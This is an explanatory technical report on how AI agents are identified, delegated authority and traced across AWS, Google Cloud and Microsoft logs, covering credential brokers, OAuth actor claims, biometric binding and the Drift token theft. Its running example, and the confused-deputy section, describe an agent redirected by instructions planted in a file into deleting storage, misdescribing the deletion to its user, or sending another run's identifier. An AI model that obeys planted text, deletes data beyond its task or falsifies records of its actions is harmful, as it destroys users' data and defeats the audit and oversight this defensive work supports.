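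The shared blueprint credential weakens this separation because software that holds it can obtain a token for any agent identity created from that blueprint. If an intruder steals the credential from one team's agent, or planted text causes that agent to use it, the next request can use another team's agent identity and permissions. The request would then be logged under an agent that did not make it. The agent identity in a record therefore shows which identity the credential holder selected, and it identifies the agent that acted only if agents cannot reach the blueprint credential.

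A company can limit the problem by using separate blueprints for agents that should not trust one another, or by keeping the blueprint credential in a separate program that gives each agent only its own token. A managed identity can replace a stored secret as the blueprint's credential, but any code that can request tokens as that managed identity can still choose which agent to act as.

Microsoft patched another weakness in April 2026. The Agent ID Administrator role, meant for managing agents, also let its holders take ownership of service principals unrelated to agents. An owner can add a credential to a service principal and sign in as it. Agent identities are a special type of service principal, which probably explains why the role's permissions extended to other types. A credential added this way would have been genuine and would have passed every check. The ConnectWise attackers used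 a similar power when they added secrets to other companies' applications. An organisation that binds credentials to agents therefore also has to control and log who can add credentials and change owners.

### Binding the code and the operator

SPIRE, OAuth and Entra all treat possession of a credential or key as the basic evidence of identity. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) objects that a key does not establish who is operating an agent or what code it is running. Someone who steals the key can run different code and still produce valid signatures. The paper's system, BAID, uses the agent's program code as its identity and ties that code to a registered user.

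BAID uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. The user first registers the agent on a blockchain, a shared ledger that participants cannot secretly alter. The entry contains a hash of the agent's program and a hash of its configuration. When the agent runs, it proves three things.

The first proof concerns the operator's face. A camera captures an image, and a neural network turns it into a list of 128 numbers, the vector v. The proof shows that v is close enough to the stored vector w:

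(v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖) ≥ τ

The left side measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, where 1 is a perfect match, and τ is the threshold for accepting them as the same person. The agent then proves that the hash of its current configuration equals the registered one. Finally, it produces a proof for each turn, covering the input, the model's reply, any tool use and the resulting state. Each proof also verifies the previous one, so nobody can remove or reorder a turn without breaking the chain. A further technique shows that the model's reply came over an authenticated connection from the model provider's server.

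Lin and colleagues tested a prototype on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory.

| Step | Running the program | Creating the proof | Checking the proof | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's face | 9 ms | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Configuration | 13 ms | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| First turn | 17 ms | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Second turn | 19 ms | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Third turn | 15 ms | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

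Checking a proof is fast, but creating the five proofs for 73 milliseconds of computation took about 162 seconds. If each further turn took about as long to prove, a run of 100 turns would need more than an hour of proving on this machine, and its final proof would be about 25 MB. Faster hardware would reduce the time. Registering an agent on the blockchain used about 508,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation, and updating one used about 129,000.

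BAID would identify run 13 better than SPIRE does, because its proofs form a separate chain for each run. If the company kept the inputs, it could match them to the chain and find the file with the planted instruction. But the proofs would not have stopped the deletion. The agent would have run its registered code correctly on a malicious file, and BAID's evidence that a reply came from the model provider does not show whether the reply was wise. Lin and colleagues say that checking the operator prevents command injection. That is plausible if a stranger tries to give the agent orders directly, but the check does not help when the orders are in a document that the rightful operator asked the agent to read.

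The face check adds two problems. An overnight agent could not perform it, because nobody is in front of a camera at 02:17. The formula also tests only whether the two vectors match, not whether a camera has just produced one of them. Unless trusted hardware authenticates the camera's output, an intruder who can read the stored vector could supply it for both.

### A credential for each task

A different approach is to use a credential broker, a service that holds or can obtain broad access and issues a narrow credential to each agent run. In the cleanup example, the container would identify itself to the broker with its SPIRE certificate. The broker would confirm with the scheduler that run 13 exists and what its task is, then request from AWS a 15-minute session of the StorageCleanup role, named "run-13" and restricted to buckets with a "test" tag.

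Unlike the other bindings, this one changes the outcome. The permission condition is now false for invoices-archive, so AWS would refuse the deletion whether the agent had misjudged its task or followed planted text. Run 13 would also appear in the log. The caller still supplies the session name, as in the original example, but the caller is now the broker, not the agent under investigation.

Run 13 must still not be able to read the other runs' credentials. If all twenty runs share a process, run 13 could use run 7's credential, and the record would name run 7. The broker can make the requests itself rather than hand out credentials, which also gives it a complete record of what each run asked for. It then has to handle all the traffic, and AWS logs the broker's address instead of the container's.

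A broker is also an attractive target, since an intruder who controls it can issue credentials for every task. Somebody also has to decide which permissions each task needs, and Zhou and Zhang point out that nobody can list an agent's permissions exactly in advance. A broker that allows too little will interrupt legitimate work, but granting every further request adds little protection. A broker works best where tasks fall into a few predictable types, as they do in storage cleanup.

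Parts of such a system are available. Otsuka and colleagues report that HashiCorp's secrets manager, Vault, added support for SPIFFE authentication in version 1.21, so a workload can obtain secrets without storing another secret to unlock them. SPIRE's SPIFFE Broker API is still experimental.

### Choosing what to build on

Otsuka and colleagues argue that identity systems for agents can't be derived by extending those designed for people. Their argument is persuasive against older sign-on standards that assume a person at a browser, but weaker against SPIFFE, which was designed for software and already handles thousands of short-lived copies of a program. They also criticise SPIFFE more narrowly for establishing identity but leaving authorisation to other systems. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, proposes an architecture for agents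 that combines existing components, but its security sections were unfinished as of April 2026.

The choice depends largely on who needs convincing. Lin and colleagues' main example is a laptop purchase between two companies' agents. The seller has no reason to trust the buyer's containers or logs, so a proof it can check independently is useful, and 40 seconds per turn may be tolerable for an expensive order. The cleanup agent works inside one company, which already trusts its own scheduler and SPIRE server. S3 also cannot check a BAID proof and would still require an AWS credential. For that company, attested containers with a broker would provide most of the benefit with far less overhead, and would work with existing services.

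### Short lifetimes and revocation

A short lifetime limits how long a copied credential is useful. SPIRE renews a one-hour certificate halfway through its lifetime, so the one in use always has 30 to 60 minutes left, or about 45 on average. An intruder who copies it together with its private key can use it for that long. A five-minute JWT-SVID would have expired partway through Storm-3168's main burst of deletions, but a one-hour certificate would have outlasted it. A shorter lifetime does little against an intruder who remains inside the workload, because they can obtain the next credential as soon as the old one expires.

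Revocation is supposed to end access before a credential expires, but SPIFFE defines no way to notify services that an issuer has revoked a WIT-SVID. An administrator can delete the registration entry to prevent renewal, but the existing WIT-SVID can still work until it expires, like the token of a disabled Entra application. A service could check every credential with the issuer, but this would add a step to each request and make the service depend on the issuer being available.

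AWS checks policy at every request, so an administrator can block temporary credentials before they expire by adding an explicit denial. If a broker has named each session after its run, the denial can apply to run 13 and leave the other nineteen working.

The SPIRE server's signing key needs separate protection. Anyone who stole it could create identity documents for every workload the server covers, and by default the key lasts 24 hours. SPIRE can keep the key in a key management service so that it is never stored on the server's disk.

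Short lifetimes also make workloads depend on the server that renews their credentials. If the SPIRE server is down for an hour, workloads with one-hour certificates begin to lose access. An organisation can set an availability target, which is the length of outage its workloads should survive. SPIRE requires the target to be at least 24 hours and the certificate's lifetime to be at least 12 hours longer than the target. Certificates issued under such a target must therefore last at least 36 hours, and one stolen with its key would normally remain usable for at least 24 hours.

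## Recording for whom an agent acts

An attested identity can show that a request came from the cleanup container, and a separate identity for each run can narrow it down to run 13. Neither shows whether the agent was working for an engineer, for another team or on its own schedule. A service can log whom the agent was working for only if the agent's credential contains that information.

### Impersonation and delegation

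Suppose an engineer named Maria asks the cleanup agent to clear her team's test storage. The company has its own storage service, which accepts OAuth tokens and passes deletions on to S3, so the agent needs a token for that service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways for one party to act for another. In impersonation, the agent receives a token that identifies only Maria, so the service can't tell them apart. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token records that it is acting for her. An agent can also act only for itself, as in the nightly run.

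| Arrangement | User in the token | Agent in the token | What the log can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts on its own behalf | None | storage-cleanup | storage-cleanup deleted the bucket |
| Impersonation | Maria | None | Maria deleted the bucket |
| Delegation | Maria | storage-cleanup | storage-cleanup deleted the bucket for Maria |

Impersonation is convenient because a service built for people needs no changes. But the service's log is the same whether Maria or the agent deletes invoices-archive, so she cannot use it to clear herself. The authorisation server that issued the token may have information about the impersonation, so its log might help, but it isn't required to share that information with the storage service. South reports that agents' actions often can't be distinguished from their users' actions, and recommends replacing impersonation with explicit delegation.

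### A token with a subject and an actor

To obtain a delegated token, the agent sends the authorisation server Maria's token (the subject token), its own token (the actor token) and the name of the service it wants to use. Its own token could be an attested identity document from SPIRE. The server validates both. Maria's token can also include a "may_act" claim, which names a party that may act for her, and the server can check the agent against it. The new token might contain the following:

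```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "storage-service",
  "exp": 1789396200,
  "scope": "delete-test-buckets",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": {
    "sub": "storage-cleanup"
  }
}
```

Each entry is a claim, a statement by the server that issued the token. The first four give the issuer, the intended service, the expiry time (14:30 UTC on 14 September 2026, written as seconds since 1970) and the permitted actions. The "sub" claim identifies the subject, Maria, and the "act" claim identifies the actor, the agent now using her authority. The server signs the token, so the agent cannot replace Maria's name with someone else's without invalidating the signature.

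Delegation requires both input tokens. If the agent sends only Maria's, the exchange can only produce impersonation. Even if it sends both, the server's configuration determines whether the new token names the agent. The server should also authenticate whoever requests the exchange. Otherwise, as Jones and colleagues warn, anyone holding a stolen token could exchange it for others.

### Adding a sub-agent

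The cleanup agent now hands the deletions to a sub-agent called bucket-remover. The sub-agent exchanges the token it received for a new one, presenting its own token as the actor token. The claims about identity become:

```
"sub": "maria",
"act": {
  "sub": "bucket-remover",
  "act": {
    "sub": "storage-cleanup"
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. An investigator can therefore trace the delegation chain, in which authority passed from Maria to storage-cleanup and then to bucket-remover.

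Under the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for token exchange, the storage service must base its access decision only on the top-level claims, such as Maria's name and the scope, and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the service can refuse a request because bucket-remover is the current actor, but not because storage-cleanup appears earlier in the chain.

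If the company discovers that someone has hijacked storage-cleanup, blocking that agent at the storage service would not stop bucket-remover from using its existing token. Revoking storage-cleanup's token might not either, because an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. The company would have to block bucket-remover as well, or stop the authorisation server from issuing more tokens and wait for the current ones to expire. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, a specification that could shorten the wait by letting systems alert one another when, for example, somebody revokes a session.

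The completeness of the chain also depends on the authorisation server. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the chain across successive exchanges. One server might keep storage-cleanup in the new token while another leaves it out. Some servers add an agent again each time it exchanges a token, so a chain with three entries may contain fewer than three distinct agents.

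Prasad and colleagues propose six formats, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether a recipient can verify it. A separate draft submitted to the IETF would add an ordered list of delegation records alongside the actor claim. Each record would include the authorisation server's attestation and, optionally, a cryptographic confirmation from whoever delegated the task. Another IETF submission keeps the original user and actor fixed for the whole transaction and records each change of agent in a separate claim. This would make it harder to lose track of the original user and actor, but an investigator would have to look elsewhere in the token for the agent that made the final request.

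### How the record loses the agent or the user

When agents share a service account, the exchange can't record which of them made a request. If ten agents all sign in as "automation", the actor claim reads "automation" for every one of them. If the agents skip the exchange and call the storage service directly with that account, the log doesn't name Maria either.

A service can also discard the information after receiving it. Suppose the storage service reads the "sub" claim to check permissions and writes only that claim to its log. The log then attributes the bucket's deletion to Maria, as it would under impersonation. According to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), existing specifications do not define a consistent way to represent the actor across different kinds of token, or a way for an authorisation server and a service to signal to each other that they support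 the actor claim. They also lack a common way to classify actors, so even a complete record might not show whether storage-cleanup is an AI agent or an ordinary program.

Something similar can happen at a tool server. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a server offers tools to the agent and calls the service that does the work. South notes that MCP has not fully standardised how the server authenticates to that service, so developers often build their own method. If the server signs in with its own account, the service may record neither the agent nor the user.

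A sub-agent can also reuse its parent's token. If bucket-remover used storage-cleanup's bearer token, all its requests would be logged as storage-cleanup's. A sender-constrained token prevents this unless the parent also shares its private key or signs requests for the sub-agent. Reusing the token also gives the sub-agent all of the parent's permissions. Zhou and Zhang describe credentials that each holder can restrict further but not expand, so storage-cleanup could pass on only the permission to delete two named buckets.

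A sub-agent may have several parents, which complicates withdrawing its access. If bucket-remover works for both Maria's agent and a colleague's, cancelling Maria's task should not stop the colleague's. Zhou and Zhang cite VERA, a system that stores delegations as a graph and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent path of authorisation remains valid.

The usual token also doesn't suit an agent that serves a whole team. In a group chat, Maria might ask the agent to clean up some buckets, and her colleague Tom might then change which ones. The "sub" claim identifies one subject, so the record could still name only Maria. South says no popular protocol supports agents shared this way.

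### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is misled into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Suppose Tom isn't allowed to delete financial records, but he can send requests to an agent whose service account can. If the storage service checks only the agent's account, Tom can have the agent delete invoices-archive. Delegation can prevent this because the token would identify Tom as the subject, and the service could refuse the request because he lacks permission, even though the agent has it.

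A token that names both the user and the agent does not help in the same way when hostile input redirects the agent. Suppose Maria is permitted to delete invoices-archive, and her agent reads a file in which somebody has planted an instruction to delete it. The token identifies Maria as the subject and storage-cleanup as the actor. Both claims are correct, because the agent used authority that Maria gave it. But she never asked for this deletion, and the token does not identify the person whose instruction the agent followed.

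A longer chain makes the planted instruction harder to find. Bucket-remover receives an ordinary request from its parent and may never see the malicious file. An investigator who starts from the deletion would have to work back to storage-cleanup and then examine everything that agent had read. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) lists confused-deputy attacks among the risks that arise as each agent extends trust to the next.

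As with the broker's restricted credentials, the sample token's narrow scope would block the deletion of invoices-archive if the service enforced that scope. Software around the agent can also track where each value in a request came from. Zhou and Zhang report that a system called ToolFence does this for sensitive values. Such software could detect that the name "invoices-archive" came from a file and not from Maria. Banning every value that Maria didn't supply would be too strict, though, because the agent also has to read a list to learn which test buckets exist.

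Another option is to ask Maria. DeCock describes an early draft, the OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge, under which the storage service could reject the deletion and return a signed description of the operation and of why it needs approval. The agent passes this description to the client application, which presents it to the authorisation server. The server determines who should approve the operation, obtains that person's decision and issues a token for the operation described. The agent retries the deletion with the new token, and the storage service checks that the token covers the same operation.

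This is safer than a confirmation question from the agent itself because the service writes the description. A hijacked agent could tell Maria it was deleting an old test bucket, but it could not alter the signed description without the authorisation server noticing. The safeguard still depends on Maria reading the description. South expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests as the number of agents grows, and warns that they will approve them by reflex. The method therefore suits rare and damaging actions, such as deleting a financial archive, better than routine ones.

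### How many organisations can tell agents from people

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports an online survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security. The survey received 228 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells identity and access management for AI agents, financed the survey and helped write the questionnaire, but the Alliance's analysts interpreted the results.

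Thirty-two percent of organisations said they could distinguish the actions of AI agents from those of people "very clearly". The other 68% are widely reported as unable to distinguish them clearly, but they probably include organisations that can do it fairly well. The report's summary and the headline of the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) both omit "very". ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* refers to workers instead of organisations and replaces "clearly" with "accurately".

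Other answers in the survey appear to conflict with the headline finding. Sixty-nine percent of respondents agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the underlying context or initiator, although only 25% agreed strongly. An organisation might be able to do this by investigating, even if its logs do not immediately distinguish agents from people. Some respondents may also have overestimated their ability, which the survey did not test.

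The answers about accounts are more useful because they describe how organisations set up their agents. Respondents could report more than one arrangement:

| How the organisation represents an agent | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| Dedicated identity for the agent | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

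Logs don't identify the agent when it uses a shared account or a human identity. The 43% is close to Otsuka and colleagues' figure for shared API keys, although the questions differed. Baron also reports that 23% typically base an agent's access on the requester's permissions, which would have stopped Tom.

A random sample of 228 responses would have a margin of error of about six percentage points around the 68%. People who answer an online survey about AI agents may not be typical, so the true uncertainty is larger. The survey is reasonable evidence that weak separation between agents and people is common, but not that two-thirds of organisations have no way of telling them apart.

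### Standards, drafts and proposals

DeCock cites one count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed to the IETF's OAuth group alone. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and publication does not mean the IETF endorses it. A working group can adopt a draft for further development, but the IETF's steering group must approve it before it becomes a standard.

Token exchange has gone through this process. A related document, *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026), covers requests that pass from one organisation to another. Maria's company would exchange her token for a short-lived grant addressed to a partner's authorisation server, which would check the grant and issue its own access token. The partner would then know whom the request was for and that Maria's company vouched for it. The IETF file on the document lists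 implementations from Keycloak, Ping Identity, Okta and Auth0, so companies can use the method before the document is formally published.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) sets out best practices for applying existing standards to agents and does not define a new protocol. The table gives the latest known position of each.

| Work | Status | Date |
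|---|---|---|
| Token exchange, including the actor claim | Published as a Proposed Standard | January 2020 |
| Identity chaining across organisations | Approved, awaiting publication | 21 August 2026 |
| Best practices for AI agents | Adopted by a working group and continued under a new draft name | 9 September 2026 |
| McGuinness's common format for actors | Individual draft | 30 April 2026 |
| Prasad and colleagues' verifiable chains | Individual draft | 15 June 2026 |
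| Transaction Authorization Challenge | Early individual draft | Summer 2026 |

The actor claim is the only published standard in the table for recording an agent alongside its user. Today a company can build a complete chain within its own systems, where it controls both the authorisation server and the services, but it cannot assume that a partner will preserve or log it.

Organisations sometimes shorten the chain deliberately. DeCock describes a draft under which the authorisation server removes internal details from a transaction before issuing a grant for a partner. This protects information about the organisation's systems but may also remove the names of sub-agents, in which case the partner's investigator would have to ask the organisation which one acted.

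### Binding the delegating person's face to the task

A token can show that someone signed in as Maria and delegated a task, but not that Maria was at the keyboard. Benjamin and colleagues propose BIND, which ties each delegation to a new image of the user's face. Unlike BAID, it puts the agent's identifier and permitted scope into the same token as the face data.

The system encrypts the identifier and scope and encodes them as a string of bits, c, with enough redundancy to correct errors later. It also converts Maria's face image into a string of bits, f. The delegation token contains the combination

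s = f ⊕ c

where ⊕ gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they match. The agent later presents the token to an identity service that holds t, the bits from Maria's enrolled face. The service calculates

t ⊕ s = c ⊕ (t ⊕ f)

If both images show Maria, t and f differ in relatively few places, and error correction recovers c. If they show different people, there are too many errors and recovery fails. A hash in the token lets the identity service confirm the result. The identity service then logs Maria's identifier and passes the recovered data to a token service, which decrypts it, logs the agent and scope, and issues credentials for the task. An investigator can use the token service's logs to trace an action to the agent, and then the identity service's logs to trace it to Maria.

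In an experiment on one face dataset, BIND accepted 96% of genuine matches at a setting that produced no false matches. At that rate, about one in 25 of Maria's valid delegations would fail and she would have to retry. False matches could still occur among a large company's staff. The basic design stores enrolled face data unencrypted, though Benjamin and colleagues say other techniques could protect it. As with BAID, a match does not show that the face data came from a live person.

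Maria can approve several sub-agents at once if the main agent plans them in advance, but any sub-agent added later needs a new delegation from her. Benjamin and colleagues suggest requiring this only for critical tasks. BIND would also not solve the confused-deputy problem. The agent works out which permissions a task needs, so if it had already read a planted instruction, it could request too many. If it read the instruction after Maria had granted permissions, it could misuse them.

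*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) puts the biometric check closer to the action. The design, from the identity company ChainIT, lets an agent make payments within set limits without human involvement. If the agent tries to pay a new recipient or exceed a limit, a person with independent authority must approve a hash of the exact transaction with a biometric check. Changing the amount or recipient would change the hash and invalidate the approval. The person could then catch a planted instruction that takes the agent outside its limits, but a harmful payment within those limits would go through without human review. The design is a vendor's proposal and has not been adopted as a standard.

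## Following one agent through the logs of several providers

A token with an actor claim can name both Maria and her agent, but this helps only with services that accept and log the token. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft each keep their own records and use their own names for the caller, so an investigator following an agent across providers has to match those records.

Suppose the cleanup agent now archives old files as well as deleting test storage. It copies them from AWS to Google Cloud and updates a catalogue in SharePoint, the document store in Microsoft 365. At 02:31:40 one night, a request deletes a SharePoint folder named "contracts". Microsoft's record lists the caller as ArchiveIndexer, an application that all twenty agent runs use. Run 13 deleted the folder after reading a planted instruction, but the investigator doesn't know that yet. Following run 13 forwards from AWS shows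 where the link between the logs is lost.

### Changing roles inside AWS

The credential broker starts run 13 with a session named "run-13" under the StorageCleanup role. That role has no access to Google Cloud, so the agent uses it to assume another role, ArchiveExport. This is called role chaining. The new session has its own temporary key, role name and session name, and CloudTrail lists the agent's later requests under those. If the agent names the new session "export", the records of those requests don't include the name "run-13".

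When an agent switches roles in AWS, the investigator can link its old session to the new one through the record of the role change. CloudTrail logs that call under the old session, and AWS's response, included in the record, contains the new key's identifier. Matching key identifiers is exact, but the investigator has to repeat it for each role in the chain, and the identifier is sometimes missing.

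The sourceIdentity field avoids the repetition. The broker could set it to "maria-run-13" when it assumes the first role, and AWS then carries the value into each later session. According to AWS, CloudTrail records the value in the request parameters when somebody assumes a role, and in the session details for other actions taken with the role. The security company Red Canary tested a chain of two roles and found the original value in AWS's response to the second role change and in the record of the final call. Searches should therefore cover the request parameters, the session details and the response.

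AWS's *Logging IAM and Amazon STS API calls with Amazon CloudTrail* explains that a role's trust policy, which specifies who may assume the role, can require callers to supply a source identity. The broker, not the agent, should choose the value.

A person or program in one AWS account can also use a role in another, for example when a supplier works in a customer's account. AWS logs the request for the role in both accounts but logs the later activity only in the account that owns the role. AWS says the customer can trace the session back to the supplier's account. That may not be enough to identify the person or program that used the role.

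### From AWS to Google Cloud

Google Cloud accepts the agent's AWS identity through federation. The agent presents evidence that it holds an ArchiveExport session, and Google issues it a federated token. The agent exchanges this token for a short-lived credential for the Google service account archive-sync, which it uses for its work.

Google Cloud's *Example logs for Workload Identity Federation* gives sample records for each step. The record of the first exchange contains the principal's full AWS name (its ARN) and the subject Google derived from it. The next record connects that subject to the service account. When the agent later creates or changes something, Google lists archive-sync as the caller and the AWS-derived subject beneath it as "delegation info".

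Even the last record refers back to AWS, so the trail is not completely broken. How far back it can be followed depends on how the customer maps AWS names to Google subjects. In one of Google Cloud's examples, the subject contains the AWS account number and role but no session name. In another, it is only a twelve-digit number, the same length as an AWS account number. With either mapping, a company could not distinguish run 13 from the other nineteen runs. If the mapping kept the session name, it would appear in Google's log, but here it would be "export" unless the company also made the agent reuse "run-13" when it changed roles. None of the examples includes the AWS key identifier or the source identity.

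Google Cloud logs token exchanges only if the customer has enabled Data Access logs for both the service that exchanges tokens and the one that manages identities. Data Access logs also cover most reads of stored data. If they are off, Google's logs may start only when the agent changes something, with no record of what it read beforehand. Similarly, AWS CloudTrail doesn't record who read a file in S3 unless the customer turns that logging on. One reason to leave such logs off is their volume, since an identity that makes 40 requests a second produces almost 3.5 million records a day.

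Even with logging enabled, Google does not record exchanges that fail because of a client error, such as an invalid credential, so an intruder's failed attempts may not appear in the logs. The record of each successful exchange includes a permission marked "granted: false", which looks like a refusal but only reflects how Google checks whether logging is on.

Federation in the other direction leaves comparable evidence. When somebody uses a Google identity to access AWS, CloudTrail can record Google as the identity provider, along with the application and user identifiers. When a workload uses an Azure managed identity to access Google Cloud, Google records the identity's object ID, which an investigator has to look up in the company's Azure directory.

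### From Google Cloud to Microsoft 365

The company keeps ArchiveIndexer's client secret in Google's secret store. Run 13 reads the secret and signs in to Entra with it. Entra's sign-in log records the application's service principal, the time and the network origin. The record contains nothing from AWS or Google, because a client secret doesn't identify who presents it.

Google's record of somebody reading the secret is therefore the only direct evidence connecting archive-sync to ArchiveIndexer, and it may not exist because it is a data-access record.

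The deletion is in a different Microsoft log, which covers Microsoft 365 activity. Microsoft gives each access token a unique identifier and records it in the sign-in log and the logs of several services, so an investigator can often match these two records exactly. Investigating an intrusion may require several logs even within one provider. In the Storm-2949 case, for example, Microsoft found that the attacker had used both management features and direct access to data.

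The company could also use federation for this hop, by configuring Entra to accept archive-sync's Google identity instead of a secret. An investigator would then know that the sign-in used archive-sync's identity, but not which of the twenty runs had signed in.

| Step | What the provider records | What it replaces or loses |
|---|---|---|
| The broker assumes StorageCleanup | Session "run-13", key identifier, source identity | Nothing yet |
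| The agent assumes ArchiveExport | New session name and key identifier, same source identity | "run-13" in later records |
| The agent enters Google Cloud | AWS role and the derived Google subject, if logging is on | AWS key identifier and source identity, and possibly the session name |
| The agent uses archive-sync | Service account, with the AWS-derived subject beneath it | The AWS role is no longer the main caller |
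| The agent signs in to Entra | ArchiveIndexer's service principal, time, network origin | Every AWS and Google identifier |
| The agent deletes the folder | ArchiveIndexer, the folder, time, often a token identifier | Nothing further |

### Shared addresses, late records and short retention

The source IP address may be the only value that all three providers record. But the company's twenty containers reach the internet through one gateway, so their requests all come from 203.0.113.64. The gateway's connection log, if the company keeps one, could narrow the search to a single container. If the company connects to AWS privately, CloudTrail may show an internal address that doesn't match the one in the other providers' logs.

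An address is more useful when legitimate programs don't share it. Tom's Hardware reports that the attackers in the ConnectWise case signed in to many tenants from the same range of addresses. That shared range linked records from customers that otherwise had little in common.

Providers also take time to deliver their records. The delay affects what an investigator can see during an attack, though not the recorded time of an event. The burst of ConnectWise sign-ins lasted less than four minutes, so a customer whose records arrived five minutes late would have seen none of them until the burst was over.

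How late an investigation can start depends on how long the logs are kept, which varies with the provider, the type of log, the subscription and the customer's settings. If Microsoft's records last 30 days and the AWS records last 90, investigators who start on day 45 can still see what run 13 did in AWS, but the record of the deletion that prompted the search is gone. Copying all the logs to the company's own storage prevents this if it is set up beforehand.

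### Matching records when no identifier survives

Without a shared identifier, the investigator has to judge which records probably describe the same activity. Statisticians call this record linkage, and they use it to match people across hospital or census records that lack a common number.

Before the agent changes a SharePoint folder, it reads that folder's list of files in Google Cloud. The investigator therefore looks for the read that preceded the deletion at 02:31:40. The two providers' clocks may differ, and one may log the start of a request and the other its end, so the investigator allows for six seconds of uncertainty. The twenty runs make two requests a second each, all as archive-sync:

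40 requests per second × 6 seconds = 240 candidate records

A random choice would be right once in 240 tries. If the investigator used arrival times, and these varied by five minutes, there would be 12,000 candidates. Forty a second is not an extreme rate for software. *When Your Agent Crosses Multiple Independent Systems, Who Vouches for It?* (Kolhe, 2026) cites a figure from the identity company Okta of 5,000 agent operations a minute, which would put 500 candidates in the same six seconds.

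Other fields can reduce the number. Suppose that one in 20 of archive-sync's requests reads a file list, and one in 50 concerns the contracts folder. The correct record has both features. A wrong record has both by chance once in 1,000 times, if the features are unrelated. The odds in favour of a record that matches both are:

(1 / 239) × 20 × 50 ≈ 4.2

The record is therefore correct with a probability of about 81%. Matching the address doesn't raise this probability, because all 240 records have the same one. The calculation also assumes that the correct record is in the log. If the company had left Data Access logs off for file reads, that record would be missing, and the investigator could confidently mistake a similar one for it.

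The investigator has three matches to make: from the SharePoint deletion to the read in Google Cloud, from that read to the token exchange that gave the agent access, and from the exchange to a session in AWS. With some further evidence, each match might be 90% reliable. If the errors are independent, the whole chain is correct with this probability:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%

Errors often have a common cause, though. A wrong clock in Google's records could make all three matches wrong. The probability that all three are correct could be anything from 70%, if no two errors ever occur together, to 90%, if they always do.

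A 73% chance that every match in the chain is correct is good enough for deciding which run's files to examine first, but it would be poor grounds for accusing Maria of deleting the contracts. The company can improve it with little effort by keeping a trustworthy session name through the role change and Google's mapping. The read record would then contain "run-13", which makes two of the three matches exact and raises the chance to 90%.

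### Adding a correlation identifier

A correlation identifier is a value that several systems log so that an investigator can join their records. The broker could generate a long random value for run 13 and use it as the session name in AWS, as part of the subject in Google Cloud, and as an extra field in requests to Microsoft. About 12 of the 240 candidates would then carry that value, all of them from run 13. The investigator could identify the exact read that preceded the deletion only if the agent's software also gave each request its own value.

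This works only if the services log the value. Even if they don't, a company can get a similar result by sending every request through a gateway it controls. Many services return their own identifier with each response, such as the one CloudTrail records as requestID. The gateway can record that identifier with the run that made the request, and an investigator can later look it up in the provider's log. This matches the log entry to the run exactly, even though the provider never received the run's name.

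An agent that attaches its own identifier may omit it, either through a bug or because planted text has redirected the agent. The investigator must then consider all 240 candidates again, although the missing identifier is a clue if every legitimate request should have one. A false identifier does more harm, because if run 13 sends run 7's identifier, the records match and the investigator has no reason to look further.

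The gateway should therefore add the identifier after the request has left the agent's container, and remove any identifier that the agent supplied. It should determine which run sent the request from something it can verify itself, such as the container's attested certificate. If other parties need to check the identifier, the gateway can sign it together with the request's action, destination and time, so that nobody can attach it to a different request.

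An outsider with a stolen credential would probably not use the company's gateway. The provider would then log a request that does not appear in the gateway's log. This shows that somebody used the credential outside the approved route, but it does not identify them.

### The Salesloft Drift token theft

The company in the example owns all the accounts that run 13 passed through, but when an intruder uses a supplier's access, the records belong to many organisations.

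Drift is an AI chat agent from the software company Salesloft, and hundreds of businesses used it to screen potential customers. Each business gave Drift OAuth tokens for its own instance of Salesforce, a service that stores customer records. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to take data from more than 700 organisations. Kolhe doesn't report that the attackers used an AI agent of their own.

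Kolhe dates the thefts to 8–17 August. Google's threat intelligence group, which he quotes, says they continued until at least 18 August. Drift revoked its credentials on 20 August, and some customers, including the internet company Cloudflare, learned of the theft only on 23 August. A customer that kept its logs for seven days and began looking on 23 August would have lost the logs from the first eight days of the campaign.

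Each customer had approved the Drift application and could see only the requests it made to that customer's own Salesforce instance. Salesforce ran all the instances, so it was better placed to notice that Drift was doing the same thing to hundreds of customers.

The thefts could also give attackers credentials for other services. The data exposed at Cloudflare included 104 API tokens. If somebody had used one, the service that accepted it would have logged a valid Cloudflare token and nothing about Drift.

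Kolhe, who works for Okta, presents the incident as a failure to coordinate revocation between organisations, which explains part of the damage. A faster warning would have given Cloudflare up to three more days to replace the tokens. But it could not have prevented the thefts between 8 and 18 August, because Drift had not yet revoked anything that other organisations could have acted on.

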